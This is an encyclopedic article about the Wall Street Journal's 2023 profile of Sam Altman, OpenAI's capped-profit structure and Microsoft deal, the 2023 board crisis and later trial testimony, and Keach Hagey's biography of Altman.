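# The Wall Street Journal's 2023 profile "The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader"

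## What did the profile report, and how was it received?

"The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader" is a profile of the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Berber Jin and Keach Hagey wrote it for *The Wall Street Journal*, which published it online at the end of March 2023 and in print on 1 April under the headline "Sam Altman Builds Our AI Future." Altman told them that he feared a reckless rollout of artificial intelligence, and that profit was a uniquely dangerous motive for developing it. They contrasted these statements with OpenAI's record since 2019. The company had opened a for-profit arm, taken billions of dollars from Microsoft and lost a group of researchers who thought it was releasing its technology too early.

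### OpenAI up to March 2023

Altman was 37 and more an investor than an engineer. He had dropped out of Stanford to co-found Loopt, an app that showed people where their friends were. Loopt never became popular, but its sale gave him money to invest in other startups, and he went on to run Y Combinator, a prestigious startup incubator. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, traces OpenAI to a dinner that Altman hosted in Menlo Park in July 2015. Google had recently bought DeepMind, the London laboratory that seemed most likely to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can understand and learn at least as well as a human. Altman's guests, who included Elon Musk, did not want Google to have AGI to itself.

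They founded OpenAI that year as a nonprofit that would publish its research. Donors pledged $1 billion, but the nonprofit received only a fraction of it. In its founding statement, OpenAI promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," a line Chloe Xiang of *Vice* quotes in a passage reprinted in the blog post *OpenAI Is Today Unrecognizable* (2023).

Training large models soon cost tens of millions of dollars. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take money from investors, and kept it under the nonprofit's board. The new arm had a "capped profit" rule, which limited investors' returns to a set multiple of their investment and sent anything beyond that to the nonprofit. Altman became chief executive that May, and in July Microsoft announced an investment of $1 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people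 tried it within five days. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest as much as $10 billion more.

Weeks before Jin and Hagey raised the complaint, critics were already saying that OpenAI had abandoned its founding commitments. Xiang wrote that these were "nowhere to be seen." Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, tweeted in February 2023 that it had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft." Altman replied on Kara Swisher's podcast on 23 March that most of this was untrue, as Prakash reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a 'jerk'* (2023). He said that OpenAI was independent and that Microsoft did not even have a seat on its board. Jin and Hagey had the advantage of access to Altman and to documents.

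"The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader" draws on investor documents and interviews with Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, the investors Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, and former OpenAI employees. The documents support the financial terms, but the evidence for Altman's motives is mostly his own word, and the accounts of quarrels inside OpenAI come from former employees whom the Journal did not name. Thiel and Hoffman were hardly neutral either. According to Kahn, Thiel had invested in Altman's first venture firm, and Hoffman was a founding donor to OpenAI whose charitable foundation also backed the for-profit arm early on.

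### Altman's stake in OpenAI

Altman told Jin and Hagey that he had taken no direct financial stake in OpenAI because he was wary of profit as an incentive in AI development. He admitted that he liked making money ("I like watching scores go up") but said he preferred that it play no part in this job. The choice was unusual, since founders of successful startups normally get rich from their shares. Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023), published a week before the profile, reported that his lack of a stake had put off some potential investors, who worried that he saw no upside in the company.

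But Jin and Hagey also reported that Altman had a stake in a venture fund that had invested in OpenAI, a stake he called "immaterial." This is an indirect interest, meaning one held through another fund or company instead of in a person's own name. Semafor had just reported that Altman "does not own even a tiny piece of OpenAI," so the Journal's disclosure also served as a correction. The article gave neither the fund's name nor the size of the holding, so outsiders could not check whether it was immaterial.

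Altman continued to make the broader claim. In June 2023 he said he needed no equity in OpenAI because he already had "enough money," as Robison reported in *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (2023). This is a reasonable argument, since a rich man has less to gain from another fortune. But he might want other things from the company, such as influence or a place in history, and no cap or disclosure covers those.

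### The profit caps and the Microsoft deal

OpenAI's main structural defense against the profit motive was a cap on investors' returns, which Jin and Hagey reported was set at between 7 and 100 times their investment. They also reported that Microsoft was investing $13 billion in total and could take 49% of the for-profit arm's profits.

An investor who put in $10 million under a cap of 100 times could take out $1 billion before the nonprofit had any claim on the excess. Kahn had described Microsoft's terms in January, drawing on OpenAI documents. Once the first investors had their capital back, Microsoft would receive 75% of profits until it recovered its $13 billion, then 49% until it had made $92 billion. Other investors and employees would be entitled to another 49%, up to about $150 billion, which would leave 2% for anyone else while both groups were collecting. If everyone hit their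 limits, the shares would revert to the nonprofit. Microsoft's $92 billion limit is about seven times its $13 billion investment, so it seems to be at the bottom of the Journal's range of multiples.

How much the cap on investors' returns matters depends on how much money one expects AGI to make. OpenAI's documents projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million. Even if the company became very successful, it might never reach the cap, and its investors would then fare much as they would anywhere else. Altman expected far more. In a *New York Times* interview excerpted in *CEO of OpenAI (ChatGPT) Sam Altman Interview* (2023), he floated figures as high as $100 trillion for the wealth OpenAI might capture. At that scale, nearly all of the money would go to the nonprofit.

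The best argument for taking Microsoft's money was that OpenAI could not train its models on donations. Altman had looked for a partner who took both AGI and its dangers seriously. He pitched Nadella at a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho, in the summer of 2018, and later flew to Seattle several times to demonstrate OpenAI's models. Former employees told the Journal that he shared the contract with staff during the negotiations and held meetings to hear their concerns. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave Kahn another good argument, that hiring thousands of salespeople might have changed what OpenAI was, and Microsoft already had them.

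### Speed, safety and the people who left

Altman said that OpenAI did not have to be the first to build AGI, and that its mission was to see it built safely. Hoffman, one of his most prominent backers, treated speed as a moral issue. The two views can be compatible, since a lab may want to move quickly without minding who finishes first, but they conflict when another month of testing would delay a launch.

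OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that could block or roll back product releases it judged too dangerous. Altman also said that OpenAI had held back GPT-4, released in mid-March 2023, to test it. Both points count in his favor, and critics of the company seldom mentioned them. But Altman sat on the board with Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, so the people who could stop a release worked for the two companies that stood to gain from it.

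Jin and Hagey's most substantial evidence on the other side concerned Dario Amodei, then one of OpenAI's research leaders. The 2019 deal with Microsoft required OpenAI to train its models on Microsoft's servers and gave Microsoft the sole right to license the technology. According to the former employees, Amodei and the people around him feared that Microsoft would sell products built on OpenAI's models before anyone had tested them enough, when they might still malfunction or be misused in unforeseen ways. Amodei also worried about a promise in OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, to stop competing with and start helping another safety-minded project that gets close to AGI first, which might be hard to keep while bound to one corporate partner.

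The dispute came back in 2020, when OpenAI began selling outside developers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model. Amodei wanted a smaller release in stages so that the safety team could study a limited group of users. He left some months later with several colleagues and founded a rival laboratory, Anthropic. Altman told the Journal that those who left had a different opinion about the best route to safe AGI.

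This account may not be fully reliable, since the Journal got it secondhand from former employees who presumably sympathized with the people who had left. Kahn had heard much the same from unnamed former staff, one of whom called the talk of safety "a fig leaf for business concerns." That source pointed to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI had limited access to it for fear of misuse, then dropped the limits soon after rivals released competing products. OpenAI replied that careful testing had given it confidence in its safeguards. The two articles support each other to some degree, though the same few people may have been sources for both.

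OpenAI's leaders also had reasons beyond money for releasing systems early. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told Kahn that a company learns how people use and misuse a system only by releasing it to them. She gave the example of GPT-3. OpenAI's main fear had been political disinformation, but the most common abuse turned out to be advertising spam. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, denied that safety had become less of a priority. He said it had been one team's job before Amodei's group left and was now everyone's. A skeptic would answer that a job shared by everyone can easily go undone, and that Murati's example shows OpenAI guessing wrong about a model it had already released. Still, Altman and Amodei disagreed in large part about method. Amodei's own company had released a chatbot, Claude, by the time the profile appeared.

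Altman also assured Jin and Hagey that in the long run he wanted a global governance structure to oversee decisions about AI, which would gradually reduce the power of OpenAI's executives. He gave no date. Of all his statements in the profile, this was the hardest to check against facts, because none of it had happened yet.

### Musk's departure

The Journal attributed OpenAI's commercial turn partly to the loss of Musk, who it said left in 2018 after a dispute over the organization's control and direction. Jin and Hagey based their description of his farewell on former employees' accounts. Musk told the staff he thought Tesla, his car company, had a better chance of creating AGI because it had more resources. When a young researcher asked whether he had considered the safety implications, Musk lost his temper and called the researcher a "jackass." Colleagues later had a trophy made to mark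 the occasion.

A week earlier, Semafor had reported that Musk told Altman in early 2018 that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google, and offered to run it himself. Altman and the other founders refused. Musk had given about $100 million of a promised $1 billion, and the payments stopped after he left. OpenAI and Musk said publicly that he was leaving because Tesla's AI work created a conflict of interest, but few employees believed this. In a timeline published in December 2024, OpenAI also described a bid for control by Musk, but by then it was fighting him in court and had good reason to tell the story that way.

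Later testimony supported the anecdote. In May 2026 Joshua Achiam, by then OpenAI's chief futurist, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that he was the researcher in question. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI chief futurist Joshua Achiam testifies in Musk v. Altman trial* (2026) describes a meeting of 50 to 60 employees in February 2018 and a gold trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." OpenAI's lawyers called Achiam to testify, so he was not a disinterested witness, but he spoke under oath and in his own name, while the Journal had only anonymous sources for the story.

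Musk's exit in February 2018 matters to the profile's argument because it changes how the later deals look. The nonprofit had lost its largest donor and could not pay for the computing its plans required. It needed another source of money quickly, though it could still choose whose money to take and on what conditions. A reader who starts the story in 2019 misses this context and sees idealists discovering profit.

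### Helion and Retro

Jin and Hagey ended with Altman's own investments. He had put $375 million into Helion Energy, which is trying to generate power from nuclear fusion, and $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which hopes to add ten years to the human lifespan. Altman said both problems were morally easier than AI. He saw no bad side to fusion, but said, "If you're making AI, it is potentially very good, potentially very terrible."

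Altman's investment of half a billion dollars in two private companies, Helion and Retro, fit awkwardly with his image as a man indifferent to financial gain, but the Journal left readers to notice this. It presented the investments chiefly as evidence of what he cared about. The print text does not allege that either company did business with OpenAI, or accuse Altman of lying to colleagues, the board or anyone else. The contradictions in the headline were between aims and incentives, and an entirely honest man could have faced them. Critics quoted in the profile thought Altman too commercially minded, and too steeped in Silicon Valley's thinking, to lead such an important technology. His backers thought his socially minded capitalism made him the right person to lead it.

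### Reception

Few dated responses to the profile survive from the spring of 2023. No public reply from Altman or Musk has come to light, nor has any sustained argument about it in other newspapers. The clearest response is in the newsletter The Profile, whose issue *The King of ChatGPT & the AI Crusader* recommended two articles about Altman from the same weekend. Its summary of the Journal's piece mentioned his wariness of profit, his lack of a direct stake and his hope that machines would free people for creative work, but left out Microsoft, Amodei and the venture fund. The summary thus presented Altman as an unusual idealist, which is closer to the print headline than to the online one.

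The other article, which the newsletter marked as highly recommended, was the *New York Times* profile of 31 March. Metz (2023), in *The ChatGPT King Isn't Worried, but He Knows You Might Be*, drew on an acquaintance with Altman dating from 2019, when Altman compared the scale of OpenAI's ambitions to that of the Manhattan Project. The excerpts in *CEO of OpenAI (ChatGPT) Sam Altman Interview* cover some of the same topics as the Journal profile, including the capped profit, but include more of Altman's case for gradual release. He thought this was safer than developing the technology in secret and then releasing it all at once. When asked how OpenAI would distribute the wealth that AGI created, Altman said he was not sure, and that perhaps the AGI could help with that. Because the two profiles appeared within about a day of each other, any reaction to one was likely to be a reaction to both.

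There was also a lot of other AI news that week. More than a thousand AI experts and technology executives had just signed an open letter asking for a pause in the training of the most powerful systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued in *Time* that building superhuman AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *AI #6*, a long digest of AI news for readers worried about the technology, named the open letter and Yudkowsky's article as the big events of the previous week. People debating whether humanity would survive AI may have considered the size of Microsoft's profit share less important.

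Praise came later, mostly through the biography of Altman that Hagey developed from the article. In *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* (2025), a review of the book in the Free Beacon, Ian Haworth called the original profile detailed, well-researched and insightful, but complained that the book was an extension of it.

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back, *The Economist*'s business column took up a similar theme under the headline "The many contradictions of Sam Altman". The column does not mention the Journal, and the shared word is not evidence of borrowing. Its argument was also somewhat different. It said that Altman had devised OpenAI's unusual structure, defended it in public and then chafed against its limits, while looking for investors in side projects such as AI devices and semiconductors. It was less exact about his finances than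 Jin and Hagey had been, saying that he owned no shares in OpenAI but not mentioning the venture fund.

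## Did the November 2023 board crisis bear the profile out?

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, less than eight months after the profile appeared, and took him back within a week. Jin and Hagey had described a chief executive caught between his fear of reckless AI and his company's need for money. The directors who fired him complained mainly that they could not believe what he told them. Some of the events behind that complaint predated the profile and involved the joint safety board, which the profile had presented as a check on OpenAI's releases.

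### The firing and the return

Three of the board's six members, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Hoffman and two other directors had left earlier in 2023, and the board had not replaced them. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn evidence for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever says that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible while most of the directors were "obviously friendly with Sam." So Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was probably already considering removing Altman when the Journal was preparing its profile.

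On 16 November Sutskever and the three outside directors voted on a video call to fire Altman and remove Brockman from the board. Their public statement the next day said, without giving an example, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. They made Murati interim chief executive, but she and other executives soon demanded a fuller explanation, which the directors would not give. On 19 November they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

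By 20 November, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever publicly apologized for his part in the firing. He later testified that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce chief executive, who became chair. Altman did not get his board seat back at first, and he agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

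### The directors' grounds

The directors' reasons came out piecemeal over the next two and a half years. In December 2023 Toner told the Journal that the board had fired Altman over a lack of trust, not over AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported, but she declined to discuss specifics. She gave some in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. According to Silicon UK, she said that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions." Toner knew firsthand what the board had been told, but she was also defending a decision that had led to the loss of her board seat.

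Another former director, Shivon Zilis, supported her account of the ChatGPT release. In testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication to it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was hardly neutral in a case that Musk had brought. Altman may also have had an innocent reason for not telling the board, which is that he didn't think the launch was important enough. Few people at OpenAI expected much of ChatGPT, and by one employee's account the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week.

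Hagey published a much fuller account in the Journal in March 2025, in an excerpt from her biography of Altman. It draws on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* (Al-Sibai, 2025), and identifies Murati as a main source of the board's information. Murati told Toner that for weeks Altman had brought someone from human resources to his private meetings with her, and stopped only once she agreed to keep some matters from the directors.

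The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has followed the affair closely, thinks one episode in the excerpt was enough to justify the firing. As he recounts in *OpenAI #12*, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of an article Toner had written, but McCauley had said no such thing. The October 2023 article criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman objected to it, and so did Sutskever, who called its publication "not far from obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing Toner. But whatever the article's merits, a chief executive who invents one director's opinion to turn another against a third is interfering with the board that supervises him.

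### Sutskever's memo

The directors' main document was a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the three outside directors, most likely at D'Angelo's request. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying," of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of *The New Yorker* described the material and notes that Amodei had kept. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description, "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations."

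Sutskever's answers to OpenAI's lawyer made the memo look weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behavior, but he had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap. He did not speak to several other people the memo named as witnesses because, he said, "it didn't occur to me." He told the lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." He also called the board's process rushed and its members inexperienced. The 52 pages of examples might therefore amount largely to one person's experience, though none of this shows that the accusations were false.

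In the profile, Jin and Hagey attributed Amodei's departure from OpenAI to a dispute over Microsoft and the early release of GPT-3. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Amodei had also demanded to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these demands. Sutskever testified that he did not know Amodei's conditions precisely but thought they were unfair. If he was right, the quarrel was about who held power as well as about safety, and the former employees who spoke to the Journal either left that out or did not know it.

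Several of the accusers then testified under oath in the spring of 2026, at the trial in Musk's lawsuit. Murati said that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person." McCauley said in recorded testimony that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that carried daily reports from the courtroom. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that Toner described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause."

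Sutskever confirmed the memo's central charge in court. His account is the most persuasive of these because he had the most to lose by giving it. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, and he had earlier said that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Murati, by contrast, had founded a competing company. But some of her evidence helped Altman. She said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had feared that OpenAI would fall apart without him.

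### The joint safety board

The joint safety board existed and did some work. Microsoft has written that it and OpenAI set up the board's processes in 2021, under the name Deployment Safety Board, and used them to review several advanced models, including GPT-4. Jin and Hagey could not tell their readers how reliably OpenAI and Microsoft submitted their products to the board, or whether OpenAI's directors could find out.

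In the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* (2025), a summary of Hagey's excerpt. Altman could have confused pending approvals with ones already given. The error still mattered because the directors did not sit on the joint safety board and relied on him to report its decisions. It also came before the profile, in which Altman offered the long testing of GPT-4 as evidence of OpenAI's caution.

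At about the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the joint safety board's approval. Accounts differ on how responsible Altman was. Mowshowitz, summarizing Hagey, writes that Altman allowed the test. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarizing the *New Yorker* investigation, reports that OpenAI advised against it but Microsoft proceeded anyway. If the second account is right, Microsoft was responsible for the breach, and Altman was at fault for keeping quiet about it. In both accounts, the directors learned of the test from someone other than Altman. McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

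Some of this was public before the profile. In February 2023, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had tested its Bing chatbot in India the previous November, and that users had already complained about its behavior. Microsoft told Semafor that its Indian tests had begun in late 2020 with "earlier models." It later denied to *The New York Times* that the tests had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that they had. Someone following the news in March 2023 could therefore have known about the test, but not that it used GPT-4 or had skipped a safety review.

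The India test is the best evidence that the danger described in the profile was real. In 2019, Amodei and his colleagues had feared that Microsoft would deploy OpenAI's models too early. Three years later, Microsoft tested OpenAI's newest model on the public without the review the two companies had agreed on. One would expect this kind of failure when commercial partners supervise themselves.

The third episode came after the profile, in 2023, and concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced that November. Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said the model did not need to go before the joint safety board. Murati asked Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such advice. Sutskever put screenshots of the exchange in his memo. Futurism reported that Murati answered "no" when a lawyer asked her, in video testimony for the trial, whether Altman had been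 telling the truth.

Musk's lawyers went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. The evidence for this is much weaker. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the joint safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position, and he had never spoken to Kwon about it. Mowshowitz, one of Altman's harshest critics, thinks skipping the review would not have been crazy, and objects only to the lie about the lawyer. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, took a stricter view. Assuming the facts were as Musk's lawyers described them, he said, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

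### Was the firing about safety?

Many people immediately assumed that the board had fired Altman for moving too fast. The directors' unusual powers made this plausible. Less than two months earlier, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recalled that weekend, a journalist had asked Toner on stage whether she would really use her authority to stop OpenAI's work on AGI. There is evidence for this reading. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI alongside Sutskever, had warned the board that the company was prioritizing product and revenue. The directors' conduct after the firing also suggests that they put the mission above the business. When executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Sutskever recalled, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the company's mission.

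The directors also talked to Amodei's company, Anthropic, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had made the first approach. He recalled that Amodei joined a call that weekend and that Anthropic was excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposal, but the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all. For a few days it seemed possible that Amodei, whose departure the profile had described, would return to run OpenAI.

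But almost everyone who took part in the decision has denied that a dispute over safety caused it. Toner did so within three weeks. Shear, whom the directors had hired as interim chief executive, said while in that job that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he had their support for selling OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz calls the safety story a false narrative that Altman's allies spread, even though he worries a great deal about AI risk and might have liked to claim the board for that cause.

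Hagey's own view is less clear. According to the show notes for an interview on the podcast Keen On America, she attributed the firing to tensions between safety advocates and commercial interests. But in a conversation that TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit* describes, she spoke of "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board" and of occasions when the directors felt misled. The second account is better evidence because it quotes her, while the show notes are a publicist's summary.

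The evidence favors honesty and management over safety as the cause of the firing. If Altman had told the directors in advance about ChatGPT, the India test and every decision of the joint safety board, they might have argued with him, but by their own account they would have had little reason to fire him. Sutskever, at least, would probably still have wanted Altman gone if Altman had been scrupulous about safety but had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about who would direct research, undermined Murati and misquoted McCauley, since most of the memo's known examples are of this kind.

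Safety still mattered, because it was what the directors most needed accurate information about. Even a board that does not object to the pace of releases must be able to trust reports about safety reviews to do its job. McCauley testified that the directors' doubts about oversight grew as the stakes "were going to get a lot higher." Sutskever told the court that behavior like Altman's would hinder any "grand goal," and he counted safe AGI as one.

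This evidence supports the profile only in part. Jin and Hagey had shown that OpenAI's commercial commitments put pressure on its safeguards, and the India test supports that claim. They had not suggested that Altman misled his board, and the directors have not shown that he did so for money. Several of the alleged deceptions look more like attempts to avoid an argument or keep control, and a chief executive without investors could have had the same motives.

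### The WilmerHale review and Altman's reply

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review had found Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." According to the company's summary, the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The review gave the same cause for the firing as Toner did, but differed from her on whether the loss of trust was a good enough reason. Its wording also falls short of an acquittal, because a board may be entitled to fire someone it is not obliged to fire.

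Outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached its conclusion. *The New Yorker* reported that the firm's inquiry produced no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the directors who joined afterwards received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this. Sutskever confirmed that investigators had interviewed him. He knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the work, but said he was too far removed to judge the investigation's integrity. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers thought Murati and Toner were mistaken, or believed them but considered the matter too small.

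Altman answered the charges in court on 12 May 2026. He testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest. He criticized the board's handling of his removal and said there had been "misunderstandings." ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes his denial: "I was not trying to deceive the board." Misunderstanding could explain the three approvals, and perhaps the silence about ChatGPT. It is a less convincing explanation for the remark he attributed to McCauley, or for the legal advice that Kwon said he had never given.

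### The power to remove Altman

Altman had told Jin and Hagey that he wanted OpenAI's executives to lose power over time to some form of global governance. Until that existed, the nonprofit board was the main check on him. "The board can fire me," he said repeatedly in public, adding that this was important. The directors did fire him in November 2023, but he returned as CEO within days.

The employees played a large part in that failure, and they may have had financial reasons as well as loyalty. The firing threatened a planned sale, valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, in which staff could have sold their shares. Sutskever, who said he had not been worried about his own equity, had expected his colleagues not to feel strongly either way. Jin and Hagey had looked for the profit motive in Altman and Microsoft, but in the crisis it may have been strongest among the staff. Altman had truthfully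 said that Microsoft had no seat on the board, but the company made the employees' threat to leave credible by offering them jobs.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, testified that after the crisis she had worried the replacement directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. Mowshowitz concludes that Altman now effectively controls OpenAI. That may be too strong, since the directors kept their legal power to dismiss him and he did not choose them by himself. But any director considering dismissing him has to weigh the possibility that most of the staff will leave with him.

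## What did Hagey's book The Optimist add?

Hagey expanded the profile into a biography, *The Optimist: Sam Altman, OpenAI, and the Race to Invent the Future*, published on 20 May 2025. The book's main addition is its account of the years before OpenAI. Colleagues at Altman's first company, Loopt, made complaints about him to its board much like those OpenAI's directors made more than ten years later. The book's account of Altman's firing from OpenAI also drew much of the attention.

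### How the book came about

Altman did not want a biography. According to the Free Beacon, he objected to "the warping of history" that he thought came from identifying a whole company with one person, and called the project "a decade or two premature." An unofficial and apparently machine-written summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, places this objection at a meeting in New York after the board crisis. By then most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to quit unless he came back, which made it hard for him to claim that he was just one contributor among many.

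Altman cooperated anyway. Hagey conducted more than two hundred interviews for the book, according to W. W. Norton's page for *The Optimist* (2025). Because she had access to Altman and to his family and friends, The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* called the result "the authorised version," though also "no hagiography."

The prologue describes Hagey's first visit to OpenAI, early in the excitement over ChatGPT. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, Altman talked about safety and the benefit to humanity, then briefly turned competitive, dismissing his rivals and stressing OpenAI's lead. In the profile, he said OpenAI did not need to be first. If the wiki's summary is accurate, Hagey saw a sharper contradiction than the Journal printed.

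In interviews about the book, Hagey has talked mostly about how persuasive Altman is. She told TWiT that he was a "fantastic salesman" whose "true superpower is as a fundraiser," and that he was "so much fun to talk to." The show notes for Keen On America suggest that she could have called the book *The Salesman*.

### The complaints at Loopt

Transformer's *Book Review*, which covers Hagey's biography and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, finds the consistency of Altman's character the most striking thing in Hagey's account. It quotes Hagey on two appeals to Loopt's board. In the first, many senior managers complained that Altman "sometimes said things that weren't true." In the second, twelve senior people asked the board to replace him as chief executive. The board kept him. According to The Economist, colleagues wanted him out both times because he pursued his own ideas without telling them.

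The later revolt, in spring 2009, was also a dispute over business strategy. Some of the staff wanted to build on a service that Loopt sold to phone carriers, one of the company's few dependable sources of revenue. Altman and his investors thought the service could never make Loopt a very large company, and he kept moving people onto new products. Managers who lost that argument had reason to resent him even if he had never misled them.

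Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist* says Altman nearly lost his job over allegations that he had helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's software. Pedro Doria's wiki reports that Altman denied knowing about it beforehand, and describes the affair as one of several grievances.

Sequoia, one of Loopt's main investors, had its own reasons to keep Altman. It believed that replacing a founder usually destroyed value, and it wanted him to introduce it to Y Combinator's startups. OpenAI's nonprofit directors had no investment to protect, and they fired him. That difference is some evidence that, for at least a few days, the nonprofit structure worked as intended.

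### Y Combinator

Y Combinator co-founders Paul Graham and Jessica Livingston put Altman in charge of the incubator when he was 28, and he started OpenAI while still running it. Hagey reports that Livingston was "surprised and hurt" to learn how much of his time OpenAI was taking, and Transformer adds that she reportedly did not speak to him for years. He had also used Y Combinator equity to help recruit for OpenAI, which some of the incubator's partners considered a possible conflict of interest.

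The Economist states flatly that Livingston fired Altman. Graham disputed this in May 2024, writing that he and Livingston had asked Altman to choose between the two jobs and would have been happy for him to stay. In both versions, Livingston learned late about something she had a right to know.

One Y Combinator partner defended Altman to Hagey as "moral" but "conflict avoidant," saying he sometimes "moves so quickly that he breaks trust." Transformer called this a feeble defense. The partner's account is at least plausible, and it would explain much of what the OpenAI directors later described, such as Altman telling each colleague whatever would end the conversation. It does less to explain a story invented to turn one director against another.

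### Selling safety

Loopt asked people to broadcast their location, so its obvious weakness was privacy. Altman raised the issue himself. Hagey writes that he "seemed to relish talking about [privacy concerns] to anyone who would listen," and that he used them to present Loopt as unusually safety-conscious. The Los Angeles Times' *Loopt CEO discusses future of mapping on cellphones* (2008) supports her account. In it, Altman warned of "a privacy backlash if someone starts not being very respectful." He said that customers in Korea had abandoned such services after a few companies became too invasive, then returned once the companies backed off. Both this warning and his warning in the profile about a reckless AI rollout locate the danger in careless companies, which makes a careful company look more attractive.

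Brian Knapp, Loopt's chief operating officer, listed the company's safeguards for a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Mr. Brian Knapp* (2009). Every user had to opt in, and Loopt sent reminders that the app was running. Both people had to agree before they became "friends" on the service, and either could hide at any time. Nobody under 14 could join. In the profile, OpenAI's equivalents were the joint safety board, the months of testing for GPT-4 and the cap on profits.

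Loopt also went to Washington, where, Hagey writes, it wanted lawmakers to see it as "a helpful partner in deciding what the regulation should be." The Christian Science Monitor's *Cellphone tracking services* reported that when members of the House panel asked Knapp about federal rules, he said a "high-level privacy framework" would help but laws might soon become outdated. The wish for global governance of AI that Altman expressed to the Journal was similarly broad. Companies can easily endorse a general principle, while a specific rule might stop them from selling something. Transformer calls the resemblance between Loopt's approach and OpenAI's later lobbying "striking."

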